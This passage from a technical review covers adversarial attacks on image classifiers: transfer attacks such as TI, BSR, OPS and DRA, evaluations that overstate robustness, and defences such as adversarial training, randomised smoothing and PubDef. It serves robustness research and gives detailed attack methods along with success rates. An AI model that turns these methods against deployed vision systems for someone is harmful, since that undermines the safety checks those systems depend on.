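Their main trick was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that version and transfer the resulting images to the real defence. CrossMax gives a poor gradient, probably because each label's final score depends on only two layers at a time, and a small change to the image can change which two. Once the transferred images were close to fooling the full defence, ordinary gradient steps on it could make them succeed.

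The transfer step in this attack used a surrogate with the same weights as the victim, a far closer match than anything a TI-DIM attacker would have. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 32.6% after the transfer step, and the later steps removed nearly all of it. So a transfer test can make a broken defence look moderately robust even when the surrogate is very good.

With only 100 images, the final 3.5% could easily be a few points off, but no plausible sampling error would bring it near 62%. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also retested the successful images with fresh randomness to exclude any that had fooled the defence through one lucky draw. They could not attack the larger and adversarially trained versions, which the designers had not released. Adversarial training might give those versions some robustness.

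Two existing checks would have shown that the original evaluation was unreliable. The first, plotting the loss around an image, revealed a spiky surface on which an attack that follows the gradient can easily get stuck. For the second, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of images, so a model with no robustness would have appeared to have a robust accuracy of 40%.

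### A randomised ensemble

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately studied a defence with almost no robustness. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, yet gradient attacks on the combined system mostly failed.

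They also built ensembles of three such systems that pick one at random for every prediction. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of different versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was about 91%. Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, makes random changes and uses the model's outputs to decide which to keep. The adaptive attack computes the gradient as if the front end were not there.

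| Version | PGD | Square | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 1 | not needed |
| One model with a front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random ensemble | 2 | 76 | not needed |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and random switching stops only Square. Random switching probably disrupts Square because using a different model can change the output even when the latest change to the image had no effect. The combination looks robust to both attacks, but neither part removes the classifier's errors.

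Under AutoAttack, the best of these ensembles reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. At the time, the best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, scored 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. Under the adaptive attack, the ensembles' accuracy fell to 5%, 3% and 0%. These figures come from 200 to 500 images per dataset, with margins of error of up to nine points, but the drops are many times larger. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so the ensembles could not have entered. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on randomised models themselves, and AutoAttack gives only a warning that is easy to overlook.

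The false result was even more convincing when the classifier had some adversarial training. One such ensemble had an accuracy of 90.8% under AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues created adversarial images using the classifier without its front end, then tested the ensemble on them, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

Here a transfer attack succeeded where a standard set of direct attacks failed. TI-DIM might also have exposed the weakness, but neither this ensemble nor the self-ensemble was tested against it. The experiments are evidence about fixed tests in general, and AutoAttack in particular. Boytsov and colleagues also cite Tramèr and others (2020), who found that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several defences that had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

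### When the attacker has no access

A defender could reply that these adaptive attacks need information that many attackers don't have. If a company runs its classifier on its own servers, keeps the weights and the defence secret, and does not let strangers query it, an attacker cannot average over the defence's randomness or remove one of its components. For that company, the success rate of transferred images measures the relevant risk better than robust accuracy does, because a perturbation that no outsider can find does little harm.

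This is a good reply, but it only works as long as the secrecy lasts. Anyone can download NRP's trained purifiers, so a company that uses one of them can hide its classifier and the fact that it uses NRP, but not the purifier itself. An attacker who correctly guesses which purifier the company uses can include it in the attack.

One transfer test gives only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy, even against an attacker with no access to the classifier. TI-DIM fooled NRP more often with four surrogates than with one, and an attacker with 30 surrogates or a newer method may do better. A defender who wants to measure the risk from outsiders should therefore test with the strongest transfer attacks available, using both surrogates that resemble the protected classifier and surrogates that don't.

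### What a sound evaluation reports

The evaluator should first give the accuracy on clean images, with and without the defence, and name the classifier used with it. Otherwise readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from the defence, as with NRP in the 2026 benchmark. The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) lists the architecture used with each defence and specifies that the input transformations were tested with ordinary classifiers.

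Testing at several budgets shows how quickly the defence fails and helps check whether the attack is working. At a budget of 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier then cannot tell the pictures apart, so its accuracy cannot be better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is well above that, the attack is failing to find errors that must exist. Boytsov and colleagues saw this with their front ends, which kept some accuracy even when the budget allowed any pixel to take any value.

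The evaluator should report both transfer attacks and adaptive attacks, using the same images and budgets, and explain how the adaptive attack deals with each part of the defence. An attacker with full access can also submit transferred images, so the best adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the best transfer attack. If it succeeds less often, the adaptive attack is too weak.

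## How well do these attacks work against current models?

The eight defences that Dong and colleagues attacked in 2019 predate vision transformers and purifiers built from diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues (2026) includes both, so it is the best single source for comparing the translation-invariant method (TI) with newer attacks.

One review sorts more than a hundred attacks into six groups. An attacker can change how the gradient is computed, transform the image before computing it, replace the loss, alter the surrogate model, attack several surrogates, or train a separate network to generate perturbations. The translation-invariant attack belongs to the group that transforms the image, although in practice it only blurs the gradient.

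The usual surrogate is ResNet-50. The victims are ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Earlier sections described three of the defences, which are an adversarially trained network and the purifiers HGD and NRP. The other two are randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator.

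### What smoothing gains and loses

Attacks that transform the image build on the momentum method (MI-FGSM), so comparing TI with MI-FGSM isolates the effect of the smoothing kernel. The table gives success rates in percent for adversarial images made using ResNet-50.

| Victim | MI-FGSM | TI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 46.9 | −6.5 |
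| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 38.9 | +1.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 15.3 | +0.8 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 16.5 | −6.0 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 23.2 | −3.0 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 19.0 | −9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6 | 41.7 | +1.1 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 25.4 | +7.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 32.5 | +5.1 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 56.6 | −1.9 |
| Diffusion purification | 13.3 | 32.3 | +19.0 |

With 1,000 images, changes of less than about four points could be due to chance. Among the larger changes, smoothing helped the attack against three of the five defences and hurt it on three of the seven undefended networks. The losses are not specific to transformers, because one of those three networks, MobileNet-v2, is convolutional, and smoothing hardly changed the attack's success on ViT, a transformer.

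The published averages over all 13 victims are almost the same, 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 38.8% for TI, because the kernel's gains on the defences nearly cancel out its losses elsewhere. On the five defences the average rose from 31.5% to 37.7%, and on the four transformers it fell from 22.8% to 18.5%. The overall comparison therefore depends on the mix of victims, since more transformers would have made TI look worse than MI-FGSM and more purifiers would have made it look clearly better.

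The same split appears in older results. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compared TI with the diverse-inputs method (DIM) on four surrogates, one at a time. Averaged over the surrogates, DIM fooled other ordinary networks 64.9% of the time and TI 51.3%. Against three adversarially trained networks, TI was slightly ahead of DIM, 24.8% to 21.6%.

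The large gain against diffusion purification fits the explanation based on spatial frequency. Added noise probably masks a fine-grained perturbation more easily than a smooth patch, so more of the smooth perturbation reaches the classifier. PI-FGSM, the patch-wise attack, gives some further support. It uses no shifted copies, but takes larger steps than usual and spreads any change beyond a pixel's budget over the surrounding pixels. Compared with I-FGSM, on which it builds, PI-FGSM raised the success rate from 8.7% to 38.3% against diffusion purification and from 5.9% to 35.3% against HGD, but by only 5 to 11 points on the transformers.

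The size of TI's effect is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues (2026) do not report the kernel width in their paper, leaving each attack's detailed settings to their code. Dong and colleagues used a larger kernel against defences than against undefended networks. The benchmark's images are also smaller than theirs, so a kernel of the same size blurs over a larger part of each image.

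Someone choosing attacks to test a defence should look at results on similar victim models rather than the overall average. A defence that adds noise or tries to remove it needs a test with smooth perturbations. These perturbations may understate the risk to an undefended transformer, so the tester needs an unsmoothed attack as well.

### Shuffled blocks

Several other attacks in TI's group have much higher averages. DIM, which is older than TI, averages 49.6%. Two newer attacks, block shuffle and rotation (BSR) and operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), average 74.0% and 91.2%.

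BSR cuts the image into a two-by-two grid of blocks at random positions, shuffles the blocks and rotates each by up to 24 degrees in either direction, filling any gaps with zeros. At every step, the attacker makes 20 such copies, averages their gradients and adds the average to the momentum. A ten-step attack needs 200 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM, TI and DIM.

The reasoning behind BSR resembles that behind TI. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the surrogate and the victim attended to different areas of adversarial images made with earlier transformations. Scrambling the picture changes which areas the surrogate relies on, so a perturbation that works on many scrambled copies should depend less on any one area. TI moves the picture by at most about seven pixels, while BSR can move part of it by half the picture's width. BSR also computes real gradients on the altered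 copies, so it doesn't need TI's assumption that the gradient stays the same.

The scrambling has to be moderate. Inception-v3 still classified about 87% of the scrambled images correctly, and the attack weakened when the grid was finer than three by three or the rotation exceeded 24 degrees. Shuffling alone and rotating alone each beat MI-FGSM, but combining them worked best. Five copies per step were enough to beat MI-FGSM, and using more than 20 added little.

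### Random operators and random noise

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, describe OPS as data augmentation applied to the surrogate instead of to its training pictures. A surrogate that first resizes its input, for example, is a slightly different function from the original surrogate. The attacker looks for one image that fools many such variants:

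$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\,op}\Big[J\big(op(x^{adv}+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here δ is random noise and op is a random chain of one to four transformations, which include ordinary data augmentation, scaling of pixel values, and the resizing and padding from DIM. The noise can be up to three times the perturbation budget, or 48 on the 0 to 255 scale. It affects only the copies used to compute gradients, so the finished image stays within the budget.

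At each step, the attacker draws N_e noise patterns and N_p transformations for each pattern, and also computes one gradient on the unaltered image. Over T steps this takes

$$T\,(N_e N_p+1)$$

gradients. The default of five and five gives 260 for a ten-step attack, and the largest setting, 30 and 30, gives 9,010. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a version of OPS with a different update rule that averages the same number of gradients per step.

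The theory behind OPS is weaker than its results. Guo and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss. They conclude that the victim lies close to the surrogate because both classify well, and that sampling the surrogate's neighbours should therefore help the attack transfer to the victim. But two models that make the same number of errors on entirely different pictures can have the same average loss. The distance between them would then be zero, even though a perturbation might not transfer from one to the other at all.

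The table compares these attacks. The success rates are percentages from the 2026 benchmark, and the group averages are calculated from its individual results. The gradient counts are for ten steps at each attack's default settings.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
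| TI | 10 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| DIM | 10 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| BSR | 200 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| OPS | 260 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

TI is far behind on undefended networks but level with DIM on the defences. Against diffusion purification, its success rate of 32.3% matches BSR's 32.4% with a twentieth of the computation. OPS reached 88.9% against the same defence. This may be because OPS adds random noise during the attack, and a perturbation that survives heavy noise at that stage is more likely to survive the noise that the purifier adds.

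The benchmark may have used more than 260 gradients per image for OPS. When Guo and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, BSR fooled ViT on 41.1% of images. OPS fooled it on 58.7% at the default setting, 71.2% with 1,010 gradients and 76.3% with 9,010, so its lead over BSR grew from 18 percentage points to 35. The benchmark's lead on ViT was 36 points, which is closer to the leads at the two larger settings, although the change of surrogate could also explain it.

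At the default setting, OPS clearly beat BSR with a similar number of gradients, so extra computation doesn't explain all of its advantage. But OPS is a poor choice for an attacker with little computing power. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that DIM, and a variant that averages over several differently resized copies, did better than OPS for the same running time.

### Is TI-DIM still a demanding test?

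TI-DIM alone is no longer a demanding enough test of a defence. Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TI and DIM only separately, so they didn't compare TI-DIM directly with OPS, but their results for randomised smoothing show that older attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. OPS fooled randomised smoothing on 69.4% of images. I-FGSM, one of the weakest attacks in the benchmark, scored 26.2%, much of which is probably error on clean images. DIM scored 28.8%, TI 32.5%, and even MI-FGSM on four surrogates only 31.4%. Someone who tested with only these older attacks would probably conclude that randomised smoothing stops nearly all transferred perturbations.

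Another attack, DRA, did even better against this defence, at 85.7%, and had the highest success rate against the adversarially trained network, at 70.8%. DRA changes the surrogate rather than the image. The attacker trains the surrogate further so that its gradients match the direction in which a picture becomes more or less typical of its class, then attacks it in the ordinary way. Most of the extra computation is for this training, which the attacker only has to do once.

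However, the smoothing kernel is still worth adding to newer attacks. When Wang and colleagues (2023) added it to BSR, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average success against three adversarially trained networks rose from 45.3% to 62.5%, while average success against three ordinary networks fell from 93.8% to 91.4%. The trade-off is the same as before, but BSR is a much stronger attack and loses much less success against ordinary networks.

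The BSR paper also combined BSR with TI-DIM and a method that averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled pixel values. This attack used four surrogates, three of them from the 2019 experiment. Four of the tested defences were also in that experiment: HGD, random resizing and padding, JPEG compression and the third-ranked competition entry. TI-DIM fooled these on 81% to 83% of images in 2019, and the new combination fooled them on 98.5% to 99.4%. The comparison is approximate because the test images were different, but the new combination left these defences with almost no accuracy. It also fooled NRP on 84.2% of images.

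An attack's success alone doesn't reliably predict its success in combination with others. When each was used alone, PAM, an older attack that also averages gradients over altered copies, did much worse than BSR. But when Wang and colleagues (2023) combined each with TI-DIM and attacked eight defences, PAM's version averaged 90.3% and BSR's 89.1%. (The paper prints 91.6% for PAM, but its eight individual results average 90.3%.) Rankings in the 2026 benchmark may therefore not hold for combined attacks.

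TI-DIM remains useful for comparing a new defence with older ones because many papers report it. If TI-DIM has a low success rate against a defence, the evaluation should now go on to test OPS, DRA and a version of BSR that includes the kernel.

### Weak baselines

Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many published attacks do not improve on earlier ones in the same group. One of their reference points, VMI-FGSM, is a 2021 attack that corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby images, and it averages 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten score lower. AI-FGTM, the 2022 attack that replaces the sign function with a smoother update rule, averages 36.3%, below even MI-FGSM.

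The pattern is similar for attacks that transform the image. DEM, a 2020 variant of DIM that uses several resized copies, averages 68.1%, and seven of the 15 attacks listed after it did worse. According to Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers often left related methods out of their comparisons, and some compared a new transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

BSR shows how much the choice of baselines matters. The 2023 BSR paper compared it with DIM, TI and three others, but not with DEM. In the benchmark, BSR leads DIM by 24 points but DEM by only six. Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, also co-wrote the BSR and VMI-FGSM papers, so the criticism applies to some of his own work.

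Some of these comparisons are unfair in the other direction, though. The benchmark gives every untargeted iterative attack ten steps, but VMI-FGSM computes gradients for several nearby images at each step, while some of the attacks it beats compute only one. A less successful attack may still be an improvement if it needs less computation. Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem and ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, but their own tables do not include it.

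Two other issues can change a success rate without any change to the attack. The first is which trained weights are used. The torchvision library, which supplies many of the networks in these experiments, has released new ResNet weights that are somewhat more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation, so two papers that both report results for "ResNet-50" may have attacked different models. Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend the updated weights.

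Measured success also depends on how the attacker stores the image. Many researchers pass the perturbed values straight to the victim model as decimal numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save an image file with whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing them. Saving as PNG only rounds each value, which changes it by at most half a unit. JPEG also discards fine detail, and was one of the defences in the 2019 experiment, so a researcher who saves every image as a JPEG effectively adds that defence to every victim model.

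### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks do far worse against most defences, even with 300 steps instead of ten. The strongest in the benchmark is L2T, which learns during the attack which transformations to combine. L2T images computed on ResNet-50 made the four transformers return the chosen label 74% of the time on average. The attack succeeded on 86.8% of images against the HGD defence, but on at most 2.9% against each of the other four defences.

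These low targeted success rates are easier to interpret than the untargeted ones because they include few of the classifier's ordinary errors. A classifier rarely gives a clean picture the label the attacker chose. Against the adversarially trained network, L2T's untargeted success rate was 48.6% and its targeted rate was 0.2%.

Targeted attacks still mostly failed with more surrogates. An attack on four equally weighted convolutional networks made each transformer assign the chosen label to at most 0.9% of images, and each defence to at most 0.1%. Liu and colleagues (2024) had much better results with more surrogates and stronger ensemble methods, so the failure may be specific to this small ensemble.

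In the results of Wang and colleagues (2026), the four transformations designed for targeted attacks average 20.7% over all victims, while four general-purpose ones (L2T, BSR and two others) average 30.4%. Without L2T, the two groups are about equal. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform general-purpose ones.

That comparison leaves out OPS because its targeted results look wrong. OPS put the chosen label on 45.2% of images for the adversarially trained network, where no other attack exceeded 0.3%, but on only 19.7% for the undefended VGG-16. It reached 36.3% against randomised smoothing, where no other attack exceeded 0.4%. Wang and colleagues (2026) do not explain these figures. The results for the defences would be unremarkable for an untargeted attack, so they may count any wrong label as a success. Until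 someone reproduces them, they are not good evidence that OPS can control which label a defended classifier returns.

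## Which defences hold up best, and what do they cost?

A defender has to choose a defence before the attack arrives. The attacker then picks the surrogates and the algorithm, and sends only the finished image, so no earlier queries warn the defender. It therefore makes sense to judge a classifier f by its accuracy under the attack that works best against it, and to look for the f that solves

$$\max_f\ \min_{(S,A)}\ \mathrm{Acc}(f;S,A),$$

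where S is the attacker's set of surrogates and A the algorithm. By this standard, a defence that stops nine attacks and fails on a tenth is a poor one if attackers can find the tenth.

Choosing first is less of a disadvantage for the defender if the attacker doesn't know which defence is running. The attacker then has to choose surrogate models without tailoring them to that defence, as if both sides had chosen at the same time.

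### Adversarial training

A designer who uses adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the allowed perturbations that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient computations to each update.

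Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, shortened adversarial training by returning to a single FGSM step, starting from a random point within the budget. They report that this works as well as training with PGD. Their ImageNet classifier took 12 hours to train and kept 43% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that reuses each batch several times and updates the perturbation and the weights together, had needed 50 hours for the same result. Single-step training can fail through what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, when the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

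Faster adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compares PGD training with the free method on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. PGD training took 35 hours on one graphics card and reached 45.3% accuracy on clean images and 21.6% under attack. The free method took about 12 hours and reached 34.8% and 14.3%.

The main objection to adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on clean images. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an undefended ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.4% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 63.0% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard. Once trained, though, such a network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

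Adversarial training should defend fairly well against smooth perturbations. As the network becomes robust, attacks on it shift to low frequencies, so the later training images have smoother perturbations. This fits the 2026 benchmark, where the smoothing kernel raised the momentum attack's success rate by only about one point.

The size of the perturbation is a bigger problem. A budget of 16 is eight times the one at which Wong and colleagues report 43%. In *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023), ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet at 8/255 kept only about 12% to 21% accuracy under PGD, depending on the training method and the length of the attack.

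### How much of the 39.7% is the attack?

The adversarially trained model in the benchmark comes from Wong and colleagues. I-FGSM's 39.7% success rate against it is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not report how many unaltered images the model misclassifies.

The benchmark's least successful untargeted attack on this model, a trained generator called ADA, had a success rate of 38.4%. The model's clean error can't be much higher than that, unless perturbations often correct its mistakes by accident. If the clean error is e and an attack's success rate is s, the attack spoils a share of about (s − e)/(1 − e) of the correctly classified images. The table gives this share, in percent, for two possible clean errors.

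| Attack | Success rate | Share spoiled if clean error is 38% | If clean error is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 3 | 14 |
| Four-surrogate ensemble | 43.4 | 9 | 19 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 53 | 58 |

The higher clean error seems more likely, because dozens of attacks of very different strength score between 39% and 44%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) also supports this. It tested 17 defended ImageNet models, which misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images on average. Nine attacks computed on undefended surrogates raised that average only to 30.0%. However, these attacks had a budget of 4/255, so they were much weaker than the benchmark's.

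Running the adversarially trained model on the benchmark's 1,000 unaltered images would take minutes and give its error rate without an attack. A published error rate on ImageNet would not be a reliable substitute, because networks can do much better on those 1,000 images. One of the 2017 defences had an error of 2.1% on them, compared with 20.2% on ImageNet.

DRA makes the model misclassify more than half of the images it would otherwise get right, whichever clean error is correct.

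### Moving an image out of its class

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the distribution-relevant attack (DRA) in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They assume that classifiers handle pictures like those they trained on and struggle with others. If an attacker can make a picture of a frog untypical of frog pictures, many different networks should misclassify it.

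An ordinary attack lowers p(y|x), the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label y for the image x. DRA tries to lower p(x|y), which measures how typical the image is of its class. Bayes' rule connects the two gradients:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

An ordinary classifier learns the first term on the right. The second term measures how typical the image is of pictures in general, which a classifier does not need to learn.

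Nobody knows the true distribution of frog pictures, but score matching, a technique from image generation, can estimate its gradient from examples. Zhu and colleagues use it to fine-tune the surrogate until its ordinary gradient approximates the left-hand side. In a targeted example, they raised the budget to 32 to make the changes visible, and a tree frog took on the texture of corn. They also ran a detector for unusual images, which scored DRA's images as further from ordinary ImageNet pictures than PGD's.

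This explanation fits DRA's success against the adversarially trained model, because robust networks tend to respond to changes that look meaningful to people. But fine-tuning may also make the surrogate more robust, and its gradients more like those of a defended network. Comparing DRA with an ordinary attack on an adversarially trained surrogate would help distinguish between the two explanations. The benchmark doesn't include that comparison, because its standard surrogate, ResNet-50, is undefended.

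### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing returns the label that wins the vote over noisy copies of an image. With Gaussian noise η of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

Wang and colleagues tested the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019. It comes with a guarantee. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has p_B, no perturbation shorter than

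$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. Length here is Euclidean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the worst case, flat boundaries separate the labels and the perturbation heads straight for them. Moving the image by a distance r then lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount, so the two labels draw level at r = R.

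Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The certified radius is then 0.64. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length 24.3, about 38 times the radius.

More samples would not close this gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying a length of 24.3 would require σ ≈ 6.4, a noise standard deviation more than six times the difference between black and white. At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote guarantees the label only for per-value changes of up to about 1.25 on the 0 to 255 scale.

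At a budget of 16, the certificate provides no guarantee, so only experiments can show how well smoothing works. Smooth perturbations are particularly difficult to defend against because a network has to combine information from neighbouring pixels to recognise an object through heavy noise. Averaging over a patch of 15 by 15 pixels reduces noise of 0.5 to about 0.03 and nearly cancels a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, but a perturbation that raises the whole patch by 16/255 still adds 0.06.

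Smoothing takes a lot of computation because every noisy copy needs its own pass through the network. A hundred copies make classification about a hundred times as slow, and a tight certificate needs far more copies. Fenaux and colleagues describe defences with guarantees as often impractical for this reason. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since the network has to classify noisy versions of them. I-FGSM's 26.2% in the benchmark suggests that the smoothed network misclassifies roughly a quarter of unaltered images.

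### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification relies on an image generator that has learned to remove noise in small steps. The defence first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise η,

$$z=\sqrt a\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\eta ,$$

and the generator then turns z back into a clean-looking picture. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input survives. With a near 1, much of the perturbation survives too. With a near 0, the generator has to invent most of the picture and may produce the wrong object. As with any filter, the hardest perturbations to remove are those that resemble the picture's own broad shapes.

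The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier or know anything about the attack, but the generator may have to run dozens of times on every image. The loss of clean accuracy seems small. I-FGSM succeeded on only 8.7% of images, so the clean error is probably no more than about 9%. The classifier behind the purifier may account for part of this result, though, and Wang and colleagues don't name it.

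The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, against each of the three defences. All the attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate except the ensemble attack, which uses four networks.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| Translation-invariant (TI) | 41.7 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
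| Momentum on four surrogates | 43.4 | 31.4 | 20.6 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 |

Adding the smoothing kernel to the momentum attack helped it more against diffusion purification than adding three surrogates did. The purifier probably removes fine noise even if it would affect several networks.

The ranking of the defences depends on the attack. Under I-FGSM, diffusion purification looks best and adversarial training looks worst. If the attacker uses the strongest attack in the benchmark against each defence, adversarial training keeps 29% accuracy, smoothing 14% and purification 11%. Adversarial training is therefore the best choice against capable attackers, even though it probably misclassifies more than a third of unaltered pictures. All three figures are low, and an attacker who combined DRA or OPS with several surrogates might lower them further.

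### Training against public models

A defender can accept weaker general protection in exchange for better protection against the most convenient attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to stop attackers who use only public models. In their threat model, the attacker can download any public network for the task and run any known algorithm on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or repeatedly query the victim. They expect the defender to prevent repeated queries by other means, such as limiting how many images each user may submit.

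With *s* public models and *a* algorithms, the attacker has *s* × *a* options, so the problem becomes a finite game. Sitawarin and colleagues first worked through a small version with four public models and one algorithm, PGD. They trained four defended networks, each on adversarial images from one of the public models. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker would choose a public model that network had not been trained against. Choosing a network at random, with the best probabilities, guarantees the defender an average accuracy of 73.0%.

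They then trained a single network on images from all four sources, using the loss

$$J_\theta(x,y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,J_\theta\big(x_i^{adv},y\big),$$

where x_i^adv is the image that attack i produces and π_i is its weight. With equal weights, the network's accuracy was between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks. One network can evidently learn to resist all four at once, so the defender doesn't have to gamble on which is coming.

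The adversarial images don't depend on the weights of the model being trained, so the defender can compute them once, before training starts. If one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary adversarial training takes time T, N epochs take NT, while N epochs of PubDef take about 16T + 0.2NT. For 50 epochs, PubDef takes about 26T, roughly half as long as ordinary adversarial training. Below 20 epochs it would take longer, unless the defender reuses the stored images for several models.

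Training on every public model would take a lot of computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small representative set. They found that how a source model had been trained mattered most, and divided the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-value limit, adversarial training with a Euclidean limit, and training to resist corruptions such as blur. The defender picks one model from each group, trains a classifier against attacks from those models, and tests it against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group proves more dangerous than the one chosen, the defender swaps it in. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they left out the Euclidean group because those models were hard to find.

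On CIFAR-10, leaving out the Euclidean source lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5%, and leaving out the corruption-resistant source lowered it by 31.7%. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

### How well PubDef works

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 attacks, generated by running 11 algorithms on each of 24 public models, half of them robust. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on unaltered images and then under the most successful attack.

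| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

On ImageNet, PubDef was about as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network was on unaltered pictures. The most successful attack on PubDef there combined several methods, including the smoothing kernel and diverse inputs, on a single ResNet-50.

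The training used only three or four of the 264 attacks, all of which used PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.3% against those attacks to 88.6% against the most damaging of the others. On ImageNet it fell further, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred perturbations vary in fewer ways than their number implies. Perturbations made on models from the same adversarially trained group did point in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.23 and 0.24.

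Attacks on several surrogates at once did worse against PubDef than attacks on one, although extra surrogates usually help attackers a lot. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles on CIFAR-10, each with one model from every group, and ran all 11 algorithms on them. PubDef still classified 91.7% of images correctly under the strongest of these 33 attacks, three points more than under the strongest single-surrogate attack. PubDef's training on all four groups may explain this. The comparison also favours the single surrogates, because their strongest attack was picked from 264, and the ensembles' from only 33.

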